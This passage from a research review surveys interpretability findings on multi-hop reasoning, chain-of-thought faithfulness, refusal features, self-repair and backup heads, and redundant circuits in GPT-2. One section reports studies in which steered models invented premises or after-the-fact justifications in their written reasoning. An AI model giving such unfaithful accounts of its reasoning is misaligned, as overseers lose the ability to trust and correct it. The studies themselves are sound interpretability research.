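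One remedy is to choose questions whose first and last entities rarely occur together. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which removing the direct shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three. The models' hidden states contained the intermediate answer, or bridge entity, such as Texas, when they reasoned in steps but not when they used a shortcut.

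Shortcuts also interfere with editing facts inside a model. If someone edited a model so that the capital of Texas was Houston, the two-step route would lead to Houston, but a shortcut from Dallas would still favour Austin. The survey cites work that traced failed edits to neurons linking the first entity directly to the last.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built a dataset around facts that have little to do with each other. One question asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so it's radon.) Each type of question has many possible answers, so that always guessing the commonest one would succeed less than 5% of the time. The models had to answer at once, without writing out any steps:

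| | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For the two newer models, the prompt also included a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave them extra tokens to compute on. Without the count, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of the two-step questions right. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, but acknowledges a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

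More recent models can answer questions that involve more steps. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 questions for an informal comparison of two OpenAI models. One question requires the model to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name (Tesla), count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number (boron). GPT-6 Astra answered correctly every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. Subramani then added steps to the start of the question. Astra's accuracy was 70% when the question described Belgrade by its place on the Danube, 62% when it also described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and 20% when it also described Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. We would expect this decline if the model has to work through the extra steps, although longer questions may also be harder for other reasons.

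### When the answer appears before the intermediate step

If a model works through a chain in order, the bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the final answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of two to four steps. They used a technique called Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a second prompt that invites the model to describe it, and checks which entity the description names. For questions that Llama answered correctly, these are the average earliest layers at which each entity was readable:

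| | First bridge entity, read at the subject | Final answer, read at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three steps | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four steps | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-step questions, the bridge entity became readable before the final answer, as expected, but on four-step questions the final answer became readable before even the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues think that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers pick out the relevant one. On this view, a shortcut occurs when the early recall selects the answer by itself.

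To test whether the model uses an answer that appears early, the researchers also damaged activations and measured how much the correct answer's probability fell. In GPT-J, damaging the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than damaging them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama, the stronger model, damage at the last tokens had much less effect than damage at the subject. Early recall therefore seems to matter more when the model is weak or the question has many steps. But these were ordinary questions about real entities, so some of the early answers may come from the kind of association that the filtered datasets try to exclude.

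A model may follow several two-step chains at once, even when the question has only one right answer. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) found that middle layers represent a set of possible bridge entities, and that a corresponding set of final answers becomes active in the output.

### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

When Llama 3 8B knew both of the separate facts needed for one of Liu and colleagues' two-step questions, it answered correctly only 59% of the time. Made-up facts are harder still to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o couldn't combine two invented facts learned in extra training. They could sometimes combine one invented fact, such as somebody's favourite programming language, with a fact they already knew.

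Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation from an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on invented facts. The model saw every fact on its own, but it saw only some of them joined into two-step chains. The researchers then tested it on new chains:

| First fact seen in chains | Second fact seen in chains | Result on new chains |
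|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

Whether the model can answer a two-step question depends on whether the second fact appeared inside a chain during training. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers look it up and the upper layers mostly convert the result into an output. In a chain, the lower layers find the bridge entity by about layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They have learned to do this only for facts that appeared in training as the second step of a chain.

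In effect, the model has to store such a fact twice, once in its lower layers and once in its higher layers. The second copies could be the deeper alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts in Llama 3.1 8B, though this is a guess.

Zhang and colleagues removed the problem for all four kinds of chain by making the model run the same layers twice, so that the second pass could use the same stored facts as the first. This fits an earlier finding in Pan and colleagues' survey that copying a late hidden state back into an earlier layer corrected some two-step failures. GPT-6 Astra also reuses its layers in a loop, and Subramani suspects that this is why it can handle such long chains.

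### Reconciling the Dallas case with the failures

The clearest negative result comes from *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens. The test prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says that three more people were each born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model must complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. The names and years are random, so the model can't get the answer from associations it learned in training.

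Every model was at least 99% accurate when a similar prompt stated the year directly. With the extra step, almost all of them scored within 5 percentage points of the 33% expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

These results are consistent with the Dallas graph. Allen-Zhu tested whether models can chain arbitrary facts stated in the prompt, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku recalled two very familiar ones. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, "the capital of Texas" must have appeared at the end of many chains in Claude's training text. The Dallas prompt is also one of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to present. Greenblatt reports that the same model does very poorly on his two-step questions, so we shouldn't infer a general ability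 from the Dallas example.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered two-step and three-step questions perfectly when Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, so the failures don't show that transformers can't learn to chain facts. Models most likely learn to do this late in training, starting with familiar facts. Until then, shortcuts may account for many of their correct answers, and the Dallas case suggests that shortcuts persist after the two-step route has developed.

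### Written steps add another route

A model can also write out its intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. Later tokens can then draw on the written text as well as on the hidden computation. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how these sources combine in Llama-2 7B. The researchers gave the model puzzles about invented creatures, so that it couldn't recall the answers. For example, if lempuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are bright and Max is a lempus, is Max bright?

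As the model generated its reasoning, several attention heads from the 16th layer onwards wrote the same answer token to the residual stream at the same time. They drew it from the steps already written, the question, and the worked examples at the start of the prompt. The balance between these sources varied across parts of the task. Dutta and colleagues looked for these heads without switching any off, to avoid triggering backups. Their results show which routes were active, but not whether the model could have done the task without the written steps.

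Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested that by tampering with the text. They took correct solutions, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model carry on from there. The results for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model, were:

| | Accuracy without tampering | Wrong answers after the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
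| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The type of error doesn't explain the trend, even though the school problems had numerical errors and the other two sets had verbal ones. Verbal errors in school problems led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while numerical errors in a harder arithmetic task did so 64.5% of the time.

Jia and Mu's experiment shows that the damaged reasoning step wasn't necessary on easy tasks, as we would expect if the question and the written steps were redundant sources. They conclude that models largely ignore their written reasoning on these tasks, which may be too strong. A model that reads "7" in its own reasoning and "3" in the question can go back to the question, then write further steps that it does depend on.

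For problems that a model can't solve without writing, some of the text clearly matters. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, left out problems that their three models answered correctly straight away. They stopped each remaining chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, and the answer stayed the same from then on. The jump came 13–23% of the way through the chain for one model and 43–68% for another.

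For one of the models, the researchers also changed a fifth of the numbers in its reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its original answer 61% of the time when the changes came before the jump, and 95% of the time when they came after it. So the text after the jump usually made little difference to the answer, though changing half the numbers in it still changed 28% of the answers.

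Other studies find signs of a model's answer before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could read the final answer from the model's activations at that point, and that pushing the activations in the corresponding direction changed the answer. The model then sometimes invented premises to support its new, wrong answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found much the same for decisions about whether to use an external tool. Their interventions reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the reversal in its written reasoning.

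However, a model may not have settled on an answer just because a classifier can detect it partway through the reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that the classifier may be detecting a candidate that the model is about to write down. The interventions are better evidence, but they show only that an early signal *can* determine the answer, not that it normally does. Hidden computation probably settles many easy questions before the model writes out its reasoning, while harder ones require the written steps.

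### A default refusal that outvotes a guess

The routes to Austin lead to the same answer, but parallel routes can compete. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it wrote "Pickleball", but when a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him.

In the second case, features related to sport still promote the name of a sport, but an opposing mechanism, a group of "can't answer" features, promotes an apology more strongly. These "can't answer" features appear to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model can output "basketball".

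Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, once chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made it produce words that suggest uncertainty. But activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. The graph therefore probably shows only part of the mechanism.

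The same balance helps explain one of the model's own errors. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. It recognised his name, which weakly activated the "known answer" features, although it evidently couldn't recall a paper of his. When the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model declined to answer.

### Sound and unsound routes to a medical answer

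Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model descriptions of patients and asked which further symptom a doctor should check for. One patient was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, led the model to suggest visual disturbances. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits those disorders.

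The routes are less clear in the case of a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The ankles and the breathlessness correctly activate features for heart failure, which promote coughing and other respiratory symptoms. But the model's answer is to ask about chest pain. Much of the support for that answer comes from features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and these features receive only weak input from the symptoms described.

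Chest pain is a good symptom to ask about here because it helps distinguish the two conditions. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had chosen the question by comparing the diagnoses or had been influenced by the urgency of a possible heart attack. They think the model combines many heuristics in such cases, some more medically sound than others, so a good question is only weak evidence of sound reasoning.

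## Backup components that take over after damage

The routes described so far all run in an undamaged model, but backups mostly become visible only when a researcher damages it. Wang and colleagues discovered them by accident. They had noticed that GPT-2 small uses several heads of each type to complete the sentence about Mary and John. To check that they hadn't overlooked any name movers, they removed all three known ones at once and were surprised that the margin hardly fell.

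Path patching on the damaged model identified other heads that now raised the margin directly. The researchers took the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name mover heads. Before the damage, four of these heads closely resembled the name movers, two attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Biologists would call this degeneracy, because the replacements have different structures and ordinary functions of their own.

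Gong and colleagues later measured how much the backups take over. When they removed the three name movers, the backups' direct contribution to the margin roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68, rising with each name mover removed. To test whether this growth mattered, they removed the name movers again but held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run. The margin ended up 0.57 lower than when the backups could respond, so the backups account for part of the recovery. That drop is only about half of the 1.11 increase in their contribution, so other components probably adjust as well.

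### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* found similar behaviour in a much larger model, on a different task. The Google DeepMind researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They removed whole attention or MLP layers, one at a time, by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts.

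Researchers compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the fall in that logit after they removed the layer and let everything downstream respond. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, because removing a layer can also break later components that rely on it.

In one example, removing the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the top answer, now lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation there was also fairly predictable from the size of the lost direct effect. The relation was closest at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the lost effect explained 92%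 of the variation in the compensation and almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether self-repair also happens outside such narrow sets of prompts. They removed single attention heads from Pythia-1B, one at a time, while it read a million tokens of its own training text. They measured

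$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit after the removal and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair on average, and the same was true in other models. But the repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Removing the same head from Pythia-410M could lower the logit by nearly the head's full direct effect on one token and improve the prediction on another. For some heads, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

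Even attention heads in Pythia-1B's last layer showed self-repair. The model runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final layer normalisation and the conversion into logits come after the last layer's heads.

### Rescaling what remains

Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$, which is proportional to the stream's overall size. When a head strongly predicts the right token, other components are often predicting it too, so the head's output points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller factor, $S'$, which enlarges everything that is left:

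$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the drop.

Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens to which one head in Pythia-160M contributed most. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, and for all of them when they set it to zero. Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, because the percentages for single tokens were so erratic that they had to cap them at 0 and 100.

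Rescaling matters less in some other settings. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation factors fixed, the backup name movers' effects still grew about 80% as much. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in a true-or-false task.

### Neurons that stop erasing

The other cause Rushing and Nanda identify, which they call anti-erasure, is a change in components that had been offsetting the removed head's effect. Suppose a head adds 2 to the margin, and a later neuron reads what the head wrote and subtracts 1.4. Together they contribute 0.6. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the margin falls by 0.6 instead of 2.

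A backup that contributes nothing until the head is gone, and then adds 1.4, would produce the same fall. These are the joint contributions of the head and the later component in the two cases:

| | Intact | Head removed | Later component removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent backup | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Erasing neuron | 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Removing the head lowers the margin by 0.6 in both rows, and the interaction defined earlier is +1.4 in both. A positive interaction usually means that two mechanisms can partly replace each other, but this erasing neuron can't replace the head because it adds nothing of its own. Removing only the later component distinguishes the two cases, because the margin stays the same if the component is a silent backup and rises by 1.4 if it is an eraser.

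On any one token, a few neurons account for much of the anti-erasure. When Rushing and Nanda removed a late head from Llama-7B, they examined the 11,008 neurons of the last MLP layer. In more than 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most had typically been lowering the right token's logit, and lowered it less after the removal. Different neurons compensated on different prompts, and no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out.

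Attention heads can also erase. Ahmad and colleagues describe earlier work by McDougall and others on a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. This head is one of the two that lower the margin for "Mary", and it suppresses "Mary" less once the name movers stop promoting it.

Rescaling and anti-erasure can both preserve a behaviour without any spare copy of the removed head, so self-repair alone is weak evidence that a model has a second mechanism for the behaviour. Because rescaling multiplies all the logits by nearly the same factor, it can't make the right answer the top token again once another token has a higher logit.

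### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that compensating components switch on at all. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They then varied the dose of this signal gradually from +1 (intact) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed), and measured what 81 later parts of the models contributed at each dose.

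A component that reacts to a failure should stay flat until the signal drops below some level, and then rise. One that simply reads the signal and responds in proportion should follow a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose, "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is absent, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the signal moves it. For 68 of the 81 parts, the slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52 of these, which means that they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights.

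The researchers fitted each line to the doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested it on the half doses. The typical error was 9% of the component's range. Components tended to respond more strongly when the model's weights connected them more directly to the neurons carrying the verdict. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary-and-John task, the experiment could test ten heads, and seven followed the law, all with negative slopes.

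This is fairly good evidence against a sudden switch, although other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. The count of 52 is weak evidence about models in general, because the researchers chose parts whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. A component with a negative slope isn't necessarily an eraser. The erasing neuron in the table has an "own" value of 0 and a slope of −1.4, so it contributes −1.4 while the signal is present and nothing after it goes. Gong and colleagues measured 0.57 with the signal and 1.68 without it for the backup name movers, which an "own" value of 1.68 and a slope of −1.11 would produce. Those heads can take over part of the job even if their output only changes in proportion to the signal.

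### Why models repair themselves

A model's heads are not removed in normal use, so the capacity to compensate for their loss seems like a waste of parameters. Wang and colleagues suggested that it comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because the Chinchilla model also compensates and was trained without it. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that ordinary training might occasionally break components by itself, which would reward robustness in the same way.

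Self-repair could also be a side effect of how transformers normally work. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream holds a rough guess at the next token and many layers act to reduce its remaining error. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so, and probably also writes a signal that the task is complete. If an experimenter removes this head, the original signal is still there, and a later head responds to it. The later head would then be a backup only because an earlier one usually copies the name first.

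Several observations fit this account. The backup name movers sit in later layers than the name movers, and they copy names on other kinds of text even when the model is undamaged. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names in the Mary-and-John task too. Rushing and Nanda also added three times the output of one head in GPT-2 medium to that head's own input. The head then contributed less, as expected if its output signals that the task is complete.

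But other heads contributed more after the same treatment. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that models don't compensate for damage to induction heads or to heads that attend to the previous token. Some tasks may be too basic, or need too many components working together, for successive layers to work on them in turn.

Anti-erasure may have a separate origin. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer before it wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

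The correction grew roughly in proportion to what the preceding layer had added. So removing a layer's contribution from one of these models should also remove some of the correction that follows, which is anti-erasure even though the model isn't responding to damage. Training evidently produces this pattern, since it was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and had begun to appear after 21%. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi family don't have the pattern, so it can't explain GPT-2's self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues suspect that dropout, which both families use, may be the reason they lack it.

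*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) attributes the Hydra effect to hierarchical structure in the training data. It points out that heads that suppress copied tokens can compensate for damage only if the context contains several similar pieces of evidence for the answer.

Redundant evidence also helps a model cope with a damaged input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, then corrupted some of the numbers. The models could often continue the sequence correctly, despite never having seen a corrupted one in training. Removing all eight attention heads from one layer hardly changed accuracy on average across layers, so the recovery didn't depend on one specialised group of heads. Garg and Beck treat this as a separate problem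 from repair after ablation.

### Finding backups by removing the main components first

Gong and colleagues devised a method for finding backups, which they call conditional co-ablation. A researcher chooses a primary set $\mathcal{S}$, such as the three name movers, and measures the effect of removing each other head $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once after removing $\mathcal{S}$. The head's score is the growth in its effect:

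$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{size}(d_{\text{after}}) - \text{size}(d_{\text{before}}).$$

Here $d_{\text{before}}$ is the change in the logits from removing $u$ alone, and $d_{\text{after}}$ is the change from removing $u$ after $\mathcal{S}$ has been removed. The size function takes the variance of the logit changes across the whole vocabulary, weighted by each token's original probability, so changes to very improbable tokens count for little. The method therefore doesn't require specifying a correct answer.

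The score separates the two cases in the table above. The silent backup has no effect while the head is present and an effect of 1.4 once the head is gone, so its score is positive. The eraser's effect falls from 1.4 to zero, so its score is negative. A head that has the same effect in both conditions scores zero.

To test the method, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name movers, and checked whether the eight known backups came near the top. They scored each ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance:

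| Basis of the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Four of the eight backups were in the top eight places, and six were in the top twenty.

The ranking could reflect the amount of damage rather than which heads were removed. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that were at similar depths to the name movers and caused similar damage when removed. With the 16 best matches as the primary set, the average score was 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Keeping the normalisation factors fixed raised the original score to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't create the signal either.

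The top eight heads also contribute to the repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held these eight heads at the outputs they had in the intact model, the margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

They then added the top eight to a version of the circuit without backups, aiming to make it respond to the loss of the name movers as the full model does. The difference between the two responses fell from 0.47 to 0.24, slightly below the 0.30 for the circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped by hand. This test covers only one removal, so it is much easier than testing completeness under every possible removal.

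Comparing 0.941 with 0.665 understates how informative the intact model is. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers in the intact model, and this ranking scored 0.93. They proved that backups can be impossible to detect in the intact model, but the proof concerns backups that have no effect before the damage, and the real ones already contribute a little.

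Activity was a worse guide to what the heads do, though. The researchers removed the name movers together with each method's top eight heads, and compared the resulting margin with the margin after removing the known backups. The difference was 1.79 for heads chosen by activity, 0.99 for heads chosen by growth, and 1.24 for random heads, so even the heads chosen by growth only roughly reproduced the backups' role.

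The method has less support beyond this circuit. In twelve further tests covering four types of head, Gong and colleagues removed a primary set and then froze each head to measure how much it contributed to the repair. Heads with higher growth scores tended to contribute more in eleven tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the researchers used growth scores to choose heads to complete circuits for continuing a repeated sequence. These heads worked better than random ones in all eight models, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five. The method also requires a primary set, so researchers have to find the main mechanism before looking for its backups.

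## Several circuits for one task, and when they count as different mechanisms

The search for backups assumes that a task has a main circuit to remove first. But methods for finding circuits often return several for the same task, and it is tempting to conclude that the model has several mechanisms for it. That conclusion depends on three claims:

1. Several circuits with little in common each reproduce the behaviour.
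2. The intact model uses all of them.
3. Circuits with different parts carry out different computations.

There is good evidence that a model can contain several circuits for one task, but much less evidence that it uses all of them. In at least one clear case, circuits made of different parts perform the same computation.

### Checking every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with all other neurons and connections deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

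Most of these circuits also had many interpretations. One can build XOR from simpler gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The researchers treated each neuron as a logic gate and accepted any assignment of gates consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 assignments per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

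The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. The counts may therefore not carry over to language models, which do many things with the same weights. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

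The counts exaggerate the variety of mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues didn't require a circuit to be minimal, so they counted a working circuit with one harmless connection added as another circuit. They also treated two explanations as incompatible if they placed the same algorithm in different neurons. Still, more than one explanation remained in their experiments when they kept only the simplest.

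### Two circuits that share 4% of their connections

A language model has too many possible circuits to test them all. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead searched GPT-2 small for one circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections.

Their method gives every connection $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$. A function $\sigma$ turns this into a value between 0 and 1, which is roughly the chance that the circuit keeps the connection. The search then adjusts all these numbers to make the following total as small as possible:

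$$\text{total} = F + \lambda_1 S + \lambda_2 C + \lambda_3 O, \qquad O = \Big(\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)\Big) \Big/ |E|.$$

The fidelity term $F$ is low when the circuit reproduces the behaviour, the sparsity term $S$ is low when the circuit is small, and the completeness term $C$ is low when the rest of the model fails without the circuit. $O$ is the overlap penalty, $R$ is the set of connections in the earlier circuit, $|E|$ is the number of connections in the whole model, and the $\lambda$s set the weight of each term. Only connections from $R$ add to the overlap penalty, so the search reuses one only if it improves the other terms by more than it adds to the penalty.

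The search found circuit A, with 1,158 of the model's about 32,500 connections, and circuit B, with 1,289. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, each one scored the right name above the wrong one in every sentence. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. For eight other benchmark tasks, the penalised search found pairs of circuits with overlaps of 5–11% and accuracies of 91–100%.

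When Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times on the Mary-and-John task, the circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits. The researchers conclude that the task has no privileged circuit. They also argue that, unlike backup heads, these circuits are all active in the undamaged model.

There is strong evidence that a task can have several very different circuits, at least if we compare their connections. Circuits A and B overlap much more, by 64%, if we compare the heads and MLPs they contain. The paper's results also give reasons to doubt that the circuits are independent mechanisms.

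The 11 connections shared by all 20 circuits reach an accuracy above 90% by themselves, so the 900 or so other connections add less than ten percentage points. Counting connections doesn't show this difference because it gives every connection equal weight.

Without circuit A, the rest of the model had an accuracy of 46.2%, and without circuit B, 45.8%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. If A and B were redundant, the model should still have performed the task without A, since 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections remained. But removing either circuit broke the behaviour, as expected of complementary mechanisms. Perhaps both circuits need some of the 96 connections they share, or perhaps the rest of the model outweighs B's effect once A is gone. Either explanation is compatible with perfect scores in isolation. The completeness term also makes this outcome more likely, because it rewards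 the search for finding circuits whose removal breaks the task.

### The circuit with three connections

Chen and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit within the 11 shared connections and found one with only three. The code for each token goes into the first MLP, then to head 7 of layer 10 (layers and heads are numbered from zero), and then to the output. By itself, this path gets 86.7% of the sentences right.

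That is strange, because this head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found *lowering* the margin for "Mary" in the intact model. The circuit probably keeps the input that determines what the head copies but drops the inputs that determine where it attends, so the head attends about equally to every token. "John" appears twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so a head that suppresses whatever it attends to will suppress "John" more. In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and suppresses the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the search has found a mechanism that produces the right answer from GPT-2's components but that the intact model doesn't use.

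The researchers also removed the three connections from the otherwise intact model:

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

If the model needed this chain, removing one link should have broken it and lowered accuracy, and removing a second should have made no further difference. The interaction defined earlier would then be negative. If the model didn't need the chain, accuracy should have stayed near 100% throughout. Accuracy followed neither pattern, and the interaction is about +68 percentage points.

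Part of the reason may be that accuracy only changes when the margin crosses zero. Suppose the margin starts at 3.5 and each removal lowers it by 2. After one removal the margin is 1.5 and the answer is still right. After two it is −0.5 and the answer is wrong. But a third removal would then lower the margin to −2.5, and accuracy should fall well below 31%, but it doesn't fall that far.

The three connections must therefore matter for reasons other than the chain they form. For example, the first MLP feeds nearly every later component, and the head also sends its output to the last layer. An accuracy of 31% is well below chance, and it means the damaged model scores "John" above the correct name in about 69% of the sentences. Lost information alone wouldn't explain this, so something that remains is pushing the model towards the wrong name. It would help to know the average margin after each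 removal.

Chen and colleagues use the table to argue that none of the three connections is indispensable. This is true of each connection alone, but it doesn't show that the model has three routes to the answer, or even two.

The set of three connections looks harder to avoid. Removing it from the circuits already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and a new search that couldn't use any of the three found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. Separate searches on the sentences that begin with "Mary and John" and those that begin with "John and Mary" did find good circuits without the three connections. But if John is always the giver, the right answer is always in the same position within each group. A circuit could succeed by copying the name in that position, without detecting which name occurs twice, so these may be circuits for an easier task.

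### Why many subsets give the same answer

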